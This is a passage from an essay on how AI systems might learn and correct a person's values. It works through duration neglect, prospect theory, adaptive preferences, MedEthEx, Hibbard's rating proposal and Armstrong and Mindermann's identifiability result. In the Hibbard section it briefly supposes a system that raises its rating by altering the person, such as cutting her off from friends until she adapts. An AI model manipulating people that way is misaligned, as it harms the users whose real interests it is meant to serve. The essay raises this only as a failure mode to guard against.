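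Mara would then choose between two bundles, each with one improvement the other lacks. The researcher would carry out one of her choices, picked at random, to give her a reason to answer carefully. Of the 190 pairs of improvements, the most informative would be those in which she picks both improvements equally reliably but would pay much more for one, as in the example of the spelling mistake and the medical advice.

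If the choice frequencies predicted her bundles as well as the prices did, an ordinary record of choices would be enough for Mara, at least for things of this size. If the prices did better, mainly on pairs with equal frequencies, Whitfill and Slocum's criticism of Bradley–Terry would apply to her values as well as to chatbot answers. Their test with 401 cases was similar to this design, but it involved no real consequences and did not include sliders, response times or ratings.

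The researcher would also have to repeat some of the bundle questions a week later. If Mara gave the same answer 80% of the time, and was equally consistent on every question, even a perfect model could predict only about 89% of her choices. Her answers might also be circular, with her choosing bundle A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she gave the same circular answers when asked again, either the improvements would have no single set of strengths for the signals to measure, or the value of each improvement would depend on what else was in the bundle.

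The experiment could not include reconciliation because researchers cannot assign it at random. The system would have to use hypothetical questions to compare reconciliation with the quartet. The results for small improvements would at least show which kind of hypothetical answer best predicts Mara's real choices.

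## Whether intensity, duration and certainty combine as the formula says

Bentham's formula gave the quartet a total of 9 by multiplying its intensity by its duration and its probability. Multiplying by duration assumes that two hours are worth twice as much to Mara as one, and multiplying by probability assumes that half the chance is worth half as much. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions and found that people often depart from them.

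### When the whole is the sum of its moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, work out when duration should multiply. They start from a record of how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels at each moment, with 0 for a moment that is neither. They then propose three conditions for the total value of an experience:

- Adding a neutral stretch doesn't change the total.
- Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
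- Replacing one part with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They prove that these conditions hold if and only if experiences rank in the order of

total = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is how pleasant the feeling is at time t, and the integral adds up v(u(t)) over time. The function v never decreases as the feeling gets more pleasant, and v(0) = 0. For a steady feeling, the total is v(u) multiplied by the duration.

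The three conditions allow many different functions v, and the choice among them can change which option scores higher for Mara's Saturday. If v leaves her ratings of 2 for television and 5 for the quartet as they are, the quartet beats television by 9 to 6. If v takes square roots, television gets 1.41 × 3 = 4.2 and the quartet gets 2.24 × 2 × 0.9 = 4.0. A fourth condition removes this freedom by requiring that raising the feeling by the same amount, for the same length of time, in two experiences never changes which has the higher total. That makes sense only if equal gaps between her ratings represent equal differences in feeling, which may not be true of a rating scale.

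The third condition is the most demanding, because it implies that the order of good and bad moments doesn't matter. Velleman's improving and declining lives would then be equally good. Kahneman and colleagues answer that earlier events can still affect how later ones feel. A strenuous walk feels different after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, and the moment-by-moment record should already include that difference. *Back to Kahneman* objects that the record would then have to capture every relevant aspect of a feeling, and that the experience would have to be fully independent of others it might be combined with. Such experiences may be hard to find, and reconciliation after a long estrangement is unlikely to be one.

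### Cold water and colonoscopies

These conditions concern how people should add up an experience. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) studied how people choose from memory. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials, then told each student that he would have to repeat one and let him choose which.

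Any sum of pain over moments favours the short trial, since the long one contains the same pain plus more. But 22 of the 32 students chose the long trial, as did 24 of 37 in a repeat of the experiment. The researchers explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last. For 21 of the 32 students, discomfort fell noticeably in the last 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale up to 14. If 8.5 was also the peak, the rule gives the short trial a discomfort score of 8.5 and the long trial about 6.5. Of these 21 students, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 whose discomfort barely fell.

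Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds. They also say that the students knew which trial was longer but didn't use this knowledge. This second claim is less certain, because six students thought the long trial was shorter and nine reported no difference. Even so, the students' judgments of duration correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16).

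Medical procedures are a more realistic test. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, had patients in Toronto report their pain every minute during colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes, and later rate the whole procedure. The later rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak pain and pain at the end, but only 0.03 with duration. Physicians' judgments of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

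Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients in the second group reported less pain at the end (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over the following years, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. Chance could explain this difference, though the odds of returning were 41% higher after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings. The longer version added only about a minute on average, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of a less painful ending than about the effect of duration.

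### Peaks, ends and averages

The evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence for a special role of peaks and ends. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from earlier research. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later evaluations, but the plain average of all the moments correlated with them about as strongly. Duration had almost no effect. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain had a higher correlation with the later rating (0.56) than the peak alone (0.44) or the end alone (0.33).

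Neither a peak-end score nor an average grows as a steady experience gets longer. If Mara judges remembered rehearsals in either way, she will rate one hour of good playing as highly as two. A system that divides her rating by the number of hours will then calculate that the one-hour rehearsal was twice as intense as the two-hour one.

People might take "how was it overall?" as a question about the average. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tried to rule this out with short films that each came in two versions, one nearly three times as long as the other. In one experiment, they asked participants to help assemble a videotape of unpleasant clips that would cause future viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. A clip's length should matter a great deal for this task, but it had no effect on how participants ranked the clips.

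Other results limit how far the finding extends. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, found that people neglect duration when they see an experience as a series of numbers, but not when they see it as a graph. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study in which peaks and ends predicted evaluations over short intervals, but the link weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks. In another study, the best predictor of how people rated a day was their average feeling, weighted by duration. By this measure, a long dull meeting lowers the day's rating more than a short one does, but a longer day rates no higher than a shorter one with the same average.

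Experiments that lengthen a task often change something else too. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* reports that people rated a longer vocabulary exercise no differently from a shorter one. But the longer exercise also had more words to learn, so tiredness and a sense of achievement might have cancelled each other out.

A system could avoid most of these problems by asking Mara during a rehearsal how she feels and by timing the rehearsal. This would give it a better record of her experience, but it wouldn't show whether she wants the largest total.

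### Years of life against health

Health economists need duration to multiply the quality weight for a different reason. In the time trade-off, Mara gave up 2 years out of 20 to be rid of her arthritis, which gave a weight of 0.9. That weight is useful only if it also applies to other lengths of life, so that she would give up 1 year out of 10 and 4 out of 40. Economists call this constant proportional trade-off.

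Attema and Brouwer, in *On the (Not So) Constant Proportional Trade-Off in TTO* (2010), found that people departed from constant proportional trade-off by giving up a smaller proportion of longer periods. This result remained after they corrected for the possibility that people value some years of life more than others. Most earlier studies that found a departure had found that people gave up a larger proportion of longer periods.

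Preferences about some health states depart further from the formula. Sutherland and colleagues reported in 1982 that people could find a bad state of health acceptable for a short time but would rather die than live in it beyond some limit, which the researchers called the maximal endurable time. No single weight for the state can represent this preference, because a positive weight makes every extra year an improvement and a negative weight makes even the first month worse than death.

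The method can also hide such limits. In *Preference Reversals* (1997), Stalmeier, Wakker and Bezembinder describe people who would rather live 10 years with severe migraine than 20, yet equate the 20 years with more healthy years than the 10. They may have arrived at the number of healthy years by taking a fixed proportion of the number in the question. A constant rate in Mara's answers could therefore come from a habit of arithmetic, so a system should also ask her to choose directly between a longer and a shorter period.

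### Probability

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the multiplication by probability in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They offered people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them chose the certain 3,000. The researchers then divided both chances by four, to a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. This time 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

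Expected utility cannot explain both majorities. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, choosing the certain 3,000 means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 means that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives

0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000)

which contradicts the first choice. Kahneman and Tversky call the extra appeal of a guaranteed outcome the certainty effect.

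Their explanation is that people multiply by a decision weight instead of the probability. In 1992 they fitted a curve to choices between gambles over money:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, they estimated γ at 0.61 for a typical participant. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability.

| Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 |
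| 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

These weights account for both choices even if a person values each pound equally. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about 2,430, less than the certain 3,000. The 20% chance of 4,000 is worth about 1,043, more than the 25% chance of 3,000, which is worth about 872.

A learner that assumes expected utility will mistake these weights for values. For example, on the trade-off view, the step from television to reconciliation was 50 times the step from television to the quartet, because Mara would accept a 0.02 chance of reconciliation in place of a guaranteed quartet session. If she weights chances like Kahneman and Tversky's typical participant, she treats 0.02 as 0.08, and the same choice implies a ratio of only about 12. In that case, a system that stored 50 would push her too strongly towards reconciliation, even when it could arrange the outcome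 for certain.

The error can go the other way when chances are high. Mara would accept 4 hours of guaranteed television in place of a 0.9 chance of the two-hour session. A learner that divides 4 by 2 × 0.9 calculates that an hour of playing is worth 2.2 hours of television to her, but she said 2.5 when both were certain. The estimate is 0.3 too low because the learner has counted her dislike of the risk as a weaker preference for playing.

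A system can't correct for this by applying the 1992 curve to everyone, because people differ and the curve describes choices in which participants read the exact probabilities. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004), participants instead learned the odds by sampling outcomes, and they tended to give rare events too little weight. Most choices in an ordinary log also depend on odds learned from experience, since nobody tells Mara, for example, how often the cellist cancels.

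Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed a way to measure gaps in value without knowing the weights, in *Eliciting von Neumann–Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. Every gamble uses the same chance, such as a coin flip. Suppose Mara is indifferent between these two flips:

- 1 hour of playing on heads, 2 hours of television on tails
- 1.5 hours of playing on heads, 1 hour of television on tails

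The extra half hour of playing makes up for losing an hour of television. If she starts from 1.5 hours of playing and needs 2.2 to make up for the same loss, the step from 1.5 to 2.2 is worth as much to her as the step from 1 to 1.5. This holds whatever weight she gives to heads, provided that playing is the better outcome in every flip. The method takes more questions than a standard gamble, and a careless answer early in the chain affects all the later ones.

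### Nearness in time

With the discount factor used in reinforcement learning, a one-day delay has the same effect whether it starts today or next month, but people often give extra weight to the present. Economists represent this by multiplying everything in the future by a further number, β, below 1.

Suppose phoning her brother causes Mara 3 units of dread at the time and brings her 4 units of relief the next day, β is 0.7, and she doesn't otherwise discount. On Friday, the dread and relief from a Sunday call are both in the future, so the call is worth 0.7 × (4 − 3) = 0.7, and she plans to make it. On Sunday, the dread is immediate, so the call is worth 0.7 × 4 − 3 = −0.2, and she puts it off. A system that observes only her choices on Sundays and assumes no discounting will infer that the relief is worth less than 3 units.

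In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found little present bias in choices about money but more in choices about when to do tedious work. A single β for all of Mara's values would therefore be too simple. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, shows how a learner can allow for the bias. Their model represents both a person's preferences and how she might fail to act on them. If she sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, the model can infer that she prefers the café and gave in to temptation. It can do this only because the researchers specified beforehand how temptation affects choices.

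### Rewards with a memory

Many value models contain the same sum over moments. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed that the probability of preferring a clip of an agent's behaviour depends on the total reward of its steps. Developers usually compare clips of equal length, which the total and the average always rank in the same order, so these comparisons can't show whether duration multiplies intensity.

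Other models let the reward depend on what has already happened. A peak-end model, for example, has to store the most intense moment so far. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network with an internal memory, so the same event can get a different reward depending on what came before it. *Preference Transformer* (2023) also learns how much each moment counts towards the judgment of a clip, so a few striking moments can dominate. Both can represent patterns that a plain sum misses. But if Mara judged her evenings from memory, such a model would reproduce her duration neglect, and a system that maximised the model's output would plan short evenings with good endings.

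Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, suggest that people may compare clips by something other than the reward inside them. Their alternative is regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When nothing is left to chance,

regret = best total available at the start − (reward collected + best total available at the end)

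Suppose that the most reward Mara can get from noon onward is 71, by taking a dull train ride to her brother. In one clip, she watches television for the next hour, which gives her 2, and misses the last train. She can then get at most 4 more that evening, so her regret is 71 − (2 + 4) = 65. In the other clip, she spends the hour on the train, which gives her −1 but leaves 72 still to come, so her regret is 71 − (−1 + 72) = 0. Summed reward predicts that she prefers the television clip, while regret predicts that she prefers the train clip.

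In a delivery game played on a grid, regret predicted people's comparisons better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to better play. This shows that a person's comparison of two clips may reflect where the clips lead. It isn't evidence against adding up moments, because the totals in the formula are sums of rewards. The regret model assumes that people know the best course of action from each point. That is plausible in a small game with clear rules, but less so for Mara, who doesn't know how her brother will behave.

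How people compare clips may also depend on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried showing people the quantities that a preference model uses, training them to follow the model, and changing the wording of the question. All three brought people's answers closer to the chosen model. That closer match makes the answers easier to interpret, but a developer who trains Mara to add up moments can't cite her answers as evidence that she values sums.

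### Prospect theory as a training method

*KTO* (Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024) builds part of prospect theory into the training of language models. It needs only a mark for each answer, good or bad, instead of a comparison between two. Training aims to maximise

value of a good answer = λ₁ × σ(β × (r − z))
value of a bad answer = λ₂ × σ(β × (z − r))

r measures how much more likely the model has become to give this answer than it was before training. The average of r over the model's own answers, z, serves as a reference point, as in prospect theory, where people judge outcomes as gains or losses rather than as final amounts. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β (not the present-bias number) sets its steepness. Because the curve flattens at both ends, an answer far beyond the reference point adds little. The developer can raise λ₂ to make bad answers count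 more.

KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, although it used less informative data. KTO leaves out decision weights. *Humanline* (2025) adds distorted probabilities to KTO and similar methods, and argues that some widely used training methods already contain a similar distortion by accident. With this change, models trained on a fixed set of answers could match models trained on new answers they kept generating.

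Both methods apply a general theory of human judgment to improve a language model. Neither estimates how strongly a particular user dislikes losses or risk, so their success provides little evidence about whether Mara's dislike of a cancelled rehearsal is part of what she values.

### Mistakes, or values the formula omits

These departures may be mistakes that a system should correct for. The cold-water experiment supports this reading, because people almost always choose the shorter trial when they see descriptions of both side by side. *The Hedonics of Debt*, a study of car loans, also supports it. Participants were much less willing to buy when the researchers raised the cost through larger monthly or final payments, but raising it through a longer loan had no significant effect. Paying for longer doesn't give buyers a pleasant memory, so ignoring the length of the loan looks like a mistake.

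The other reading is that the formula leaves out things people want. A colonoscopy takes half an hour, but a patient may remember it for years. Mara may care more about having a good last evening with her brother to look back on than about an extra hour of ordinary company. She may also value security. A guaranteed rehearsal lets her invite a friend to listen and spares her a morning of checking her phone. Valuing security could explain why Kahneman and Tversky's participants wanted the certain 3,000 but stopped favouring the smaller prize when neither option was certain. It would not explain why people give extra weight to a 0.02 chance.

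If Mara cares about the memory and the worry, a system can keep the multiplication and add them as further outcomes, giving the memory a positive value and the worry a negative one. If she is making a mistake, adding them would lead the system to treat that mistake as part of her values.

Experiments can sometimes separate the two readings. To find out whether she values memories, a researcher could vary the memory and the experience independently. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* asked people to choose between 10 hours of pain they would never recall and 1 hour they would soon recall, then changed the durations to see when their preference switched. These choices can be hard to interpret, since someone may dislike a painful memory and still want her memory to be intact, so the researchers also asked people why they made each choice.

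A system could ask Mara a simpler question by showing her two rehearsals on a graph, the second identical except for an extra half hour of pleasant but less exciting music at the end. If she prefers the shorter one from memory but the longer one on the graph, she probably neglected duration when remembering them. If she still prefers the shorter one on the graph and says she wants to finish on the best piece, the ending matters to her.

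To test certainty, the system could vary how soon she learns whether a risky session will take place. If she accepts fewer hours of television in place of the session only when she has to wait a week to find out, the waiting bothers her, and the system should count it against the risky session. If she accepts equally few when the cellist will tell her within a minute, worry and spoiled plans can't be the reason. Decision weights would be the better explanation, unless she also says she dislikes leaving things to chance.

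A similar check is possible for present bias, because a person can say in advance which of her choices she wants to keep. Augenblick and colleagues offered participants the chance to bind themselves to their earlier plans for the work. Those who showed more present bias were more likely to accept, which suggests that they saw their later choices as lapses. However, few would pay even a small amount to be bound. If Mara asks the system on Friday to hold her to Sunday's phone call, the system has some evidence that the call is worth more to her than her choices on Sundays suggest.

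## Who corrects a person's trade-offs when they mislead

If Mara asks the system on Friday to hold her to Sunday's phone call, she has noticed the problem herself. Her other trade-offs can mislead the system without her noticing. She may put a low value on rehearsals because she has never played with good musicians, or choose television because she has watched it every Saturday since she was ten. She may also have stopped wanting something because she doesn't expect to get it.

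### Lowered expectations

Philosophers call a preference of this last kind adaptive. Jon Elster gave the best-known analysis in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox, whose preference changes without his choosing it, with someone who deliberately trains herself out of a hopeless wish.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. People who have gone without schooling or safety for long enough may say they are content, and a policy that only satisfies preferences would leave them as they are. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, uses Sen's point to criticize training AI systems on preferences.

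Anderson and colleagues describe a patient who fits the pattern, though they don't use the term. He has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him, and his career and social life have suffered. Simple, safe surgery would remove the growth, but he refuses it because he is convinced he is fated to be an outcast. A system that learned his exchange rates would record that he gives up almost nothing for friends or a better job and infer that neither matters much to him.

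However, a low weight doesn't prove adaptation. Many people adjust to an illness or a loss and live well, and they might resent a system that treated their contentment as a symptom. On Elster's account, a preference is adaptive because of how it came about, which a record of choices doesn't show. Mara might put little value on reconciling with her brother because she has lost hope, or because she has thought about it and decided she is better off without him.

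### Judges who know more than she does

One solution is to let someone else correct her. Mill relies on such a test to support his claim that some pleasures outrank any amount of others. He considers only people who have known both pleasures competent to compare them, and if they disagree, he accepts the majority's verdict. The test is appealing in the patient's case because people who have had the surgery know what life is like before and after it, while he knows only what it is like before.

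Anderson and colleagues used ethicists as the judges. Their program MedEthEx advises a health worker whose patient has refused treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force treatment on him. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting his autonomy. Given the levels the program allows for each duty, there are 18 possible cases. The researchers trained it on four:

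| Patient's refusal | Fully autonomous? | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Yes | Accept |
| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he believes he has no cancer | No | Try again |
| Surgery on the facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | No | Try again |

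The answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The program learned a rule from these answers that also covered the other 14 cases. Under this rule, the worker should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in his life. The worker should therefore try again in seven of the 18 cases and accept the refusal in the other 11.

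The worker can use the rule to decide how to respond to an adaptive preference, but not to detect one. Someone has to enter whether the decision is fully autonomous. In the fourth case the doctor does this, and thinks the refusal comes from depression. The religious patient and the resigned patient both act on settled convictions, but the program treats them differently because someone has already judged that only the religious patient's conviction is properly his own.

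### What is wrong with the judges

A panel's majority verdict may not fit a particular person. Suppose nine out of ten people who know both quartets and television prefer quartets, and Mara is the tenth. A system that adopts the majority's verdict will send her to rehearsals she doesn't enjoy. It would do better to treat the verdict as evidence and expect her to like the quartet until her own choices show otherwise.

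Judges also disagree. Anderson and colleagues say that their method can learn a principle only as far as ethicists agree on particular cases, and they chose medical ethics partly because agreement is more common there. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people differ even about what counts as a mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side.

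The judges may also favour what they have learned to enjoy. Someone who has played the violin for twenty years knows quartets well, but those years have also trained her ear and given her musical friends. People who hated their lessons gave up early and never qualified as judges. Mill considered people who know both kinds of pleasure and still choose the lower one, and suggested that they had lost the capacity for the higher. If the test excludes them for that reason, it can hardly ever come out against the higher pleasure.

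### Her own experience of both

Mara could be her own competent judge. She could spend a month going to rehearsals and a month watching television, then set her exchange rate again. This drops the panel but keeps Mill's reason for the test, that comparing two things requires knowing both.

The method works best for things she can try and then stop. She cannot try reconciliation for a month and return to where she was, and the patient cannot try surgery and then undo it. Experience may change her tastes as well as inform them. After a month of rehearsals she will play better and enjoy it more, so the system must decide whether her first exchange rate was a mistake or her tastes have changed since.

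Experience may not even correct her beliefs. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but tends to perceive a failure as a success when she expects success. They prove that, under fairly general starting beliefs, there is some chance that she picks a worse option forever and grows more and more certain that it is the best. If Mara is sure that television relaxes her, she may remember a dull evening as a restful one. The theorem does not establish how often this happens to real people.

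### What she would choose if she knew everything

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's view, a person's good depends on what such an idealised version of herself would want for her as she actually is, so the person is still the judge, but with better information.

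David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted in the 1990s that anyone could be informed in this way about whole lives. To know what a life is like, a person may have to live it, and having lived one life changes how the next one feels. Sobel's example is Amish life, where not knowing the alternatives is part of the experience. Someone who remembered ten other lives could not experience it as an Amish person does. Amnesia between lives would solve this, but she would eventually have to remember them all at once and compare them. Rosati adds that a person able to appreciate every possible life might be so unlike Mara that it is unclear why Mara should accept her verdict.

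These objections are less serious for a system that only has to help with Saturday. Lonnie needed one fact, and Mara may need to know only that her brother has asked a cousin about her. But someone has to select the facts and the order in which to show them. Mara may choose differently if the system shows her photographs of their childhood before her brother's angry letters than if it shows her the letters first.

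### Preferences about her own preferences

Mara may wish that she cared less about television. Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), gives wishes like this a formal role. His system would first collect small preferences from a person's mental models and record how strong each one is. Each preference would compare situations that differ in one respect. The system would then generalise these preferences and add them up, using the person's preferences about her own preferences to raise or lower their weights.

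Suppose an evening of television has a weight of 6 and a rehearsal has a weight of 5. If Mara's wish reduces television's weight by a third, to 4, the rehearsal outweighs it. If the wish reduces it by only a tenth, to 5.4, television still outweighs the rehearsal. Armstrong doesn't let a wish about oneself win automatically, so a vague desire to fit some ideal need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. He also separates what someone wants from her false beliefs about how to get it. If she wants to date a man only because she wrongly expects this to make her happy and respected, the system should preserve her desire for happiness and respect and steer her away from him.

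The method can correct an adaptive preference only if the person's preferences about his own preferences have not adapted too. If the patient wishes he still wanted company, the system can give company more weight. But if he has also come to think that wanting company is childish, the system will lower the weight further.

Asking about such wishes is also risky, because a question can create the preference it is meant to reveal. Armstrong would therefore rely on short hypothetical questions that don't take the person far from her ordinary state of mind. He also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really want, whatever it says.

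### A modelled person who rates her history

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to put the questions to a model of the person. A system observes people for a long time and learns to predict how they talk and act. It then presents a possible history to the modelled person and has her rate it from 0 to 1. Because the model gives probabilities instead of a single answer, Hibbard averages:

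rating = sum of (probability of each answer × the answer) / sum of the probabilities

If the modelled Mara answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.5 with probability 0.3, and otherwise gives no answer in time, the history gets (0.48 + 0.15) / 0.9 = 0.7. The system can put far more histories to the model than to Mara herself.

Hibbard warned that if the person in each future rates her own life, the system could raise the rating by changing her. His example is an AI that operates on a human's brain. Lowering her expectations would also raise the rating. If a system cut Mara off from her friends until she no longer missed them, the future Mara might rate her life 0.9. Hibbard therefore has the present Mara do the rating. A model of her present self explores a simulation of the future by sight and sound and rates it, so the system gains nothing by altering her later.

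This stops the system from gaining from new adaptation, but any resignation she already feels still affects the ratings. Hibbard would also relearn people's values at regular intervals, because he thinks it would be catastrophic for AI to keep serving values that humanity had outgrown. Relearning would pick up any adaptation that had happened in the meantime, whatever caused it.

Hibbard's proposal still uses external judges for young children, because models of their parents or guardians supply the ratings. He concedes that visualising a future is less accurate than living in it, and relies on averaging over many people to cancel out inconsistent ratings. A model of Mara alone would have no other people's ratings to average with hers. Any working version would also have to approximate Hibbard's equations, which are too demanding to compute exactly.

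### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system cannot identify Mara's values and mistakes by looking for the best explanation of everything she does. They divide an explanation into a reward function, which represents what a person values, and a planner, which represents how she gets from her values to her behaviour, including her mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

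Suppose Mara watches television every Sunday instead of phoning her brother. Two explanations fit:

- The call is worth 1 and television 0, and she always picks the option that is worth less.
- The call is worth 0 and television 1, and she always picks the option that is worth more.

A system that concludes Mara wants to phone will push her to call, while one that concludes she doesn't will leave her alone. Observing more Sundays doesn't help, because under both explanations she watches television every Sunday. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem depends on the same problem, and *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that guessing doesn't solve it. A procedure that recommends the call with a probability of 0.7 is right 70% of the time if Mara wants to phone and at most 30% of the time if she doesn't. In general, no procedure can be right more than half the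 time in both cases.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a short extra instruction, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that Mara values nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wanted to do exactly what she did at every moment and has never made a mistake.

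A sensible account of her would have to state when she procrastinates, how much a guaranteed outcome attracts her, and hundreds of other details. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it would be longer than the absurd ones. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the sensible account was the shortest, but they would already have to know that account.

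Mara's regrets don't solve the problem, because saying "I should have called" is also behaviour that the system has to interpret. So is asking on Friday to be held to Sunday's call. That request is evidence of her values only if the system assumes that she represents them better on Friday than on Sunday. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They think people share many of them, which would explain why friends often agree about when someone is making a mistake.

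Examining how a person reaches a decision can help. In one of their examples, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She might want to win his money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she might want to flatter him by losing and be judging her chances by his confident manner. She calls in both cases, but if she were a computer program, inspecting the code could show which estimate it used. This still assumes that the parts of the code mean what their labels suggest, and the parts of Mara's brain have no such labels. In his later research agenda, Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because the same action can fit different preferences.

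### Recent attempts to correct learned preferences

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to study people's errors where their goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts their result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards, then learning to infer rewards from behaviour. Mara could play games for points, and the system could learn how often she slips or plans badly. It would then have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes with her brother as she does in games.

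Watching her in different circumstances can also help. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify a person's rewards, apart from a constant. This is consistent with the earlier result because the proof assumes a particular way that values lead to choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much such assumptions matter when a person is still learning what to choose. If a system assumes only that her average shortfall eventually vanishes, it can learn her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the rest. If it also assumes that her mistakes follow the exponential formula behind Bradley–Terry, it can bound its error in estimating the sizes of her rewards.

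Biechy and colleagues ask whether an observer can detect a bias at all. Suppose the quartet goes well 70% of the time and television 50%, but Mara perceives one failure in five as a success. To her they seem to go well 76% and 60% of the time. She acts exactly like an unbiased person for whom those are the true rates, so an observer who sees only her actions cannot tell the two apart. The theorem does not cover a system that also knows how the evenings actually went, since it could compare them with her choices.

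To test whether people discount bad news about their favourites, the researchers propose that the observer make one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person learns from the failures and stops choosing that option, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. For Mara, the observer could make her television malfunction for a fortnight and see whether she still called it relaxing. The test would not detect a fixed tendency to overlook successes, because Mara would then perceive the forced failures just as an unbiased person would.

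Other recent papers raise concerns about the corrector. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI, so a system that satisfies every stated preference may have shaped those preferences first. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personal assistants for treating the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target. A system that keeps updating avoids this mistake but has more opportunities to influence its user. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow what people aspire to on reflection, such as accuracy over flattery, rather than their pooled preferences. Most people may well share that aspiration, but a developer who assumes it on Mara's behalf is judging her trade-offs for her.

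### What has to come from outside

Every method of correction needs an assumption that Mara's choices cannot supply:

| Method | Who decides | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Ethicists and the health worker | That they can tell when a decision is not the patient's own |
| Experience of both options | Mara afterwards | That experience informed her more than it changed or misled her |
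| Full information | An idealised Mara | Which facts matter, and in what order to present them |
| Preferences about preferences | Mara on reflection | How far a wish about herself should change a weight |
| Hibbard's ratings | A model of the present Mara | That the model answers as she would, and that her present view should count |
| Tasks with known rewards | Mara, after allowing for errors | That she makes the same errors elsewhere |

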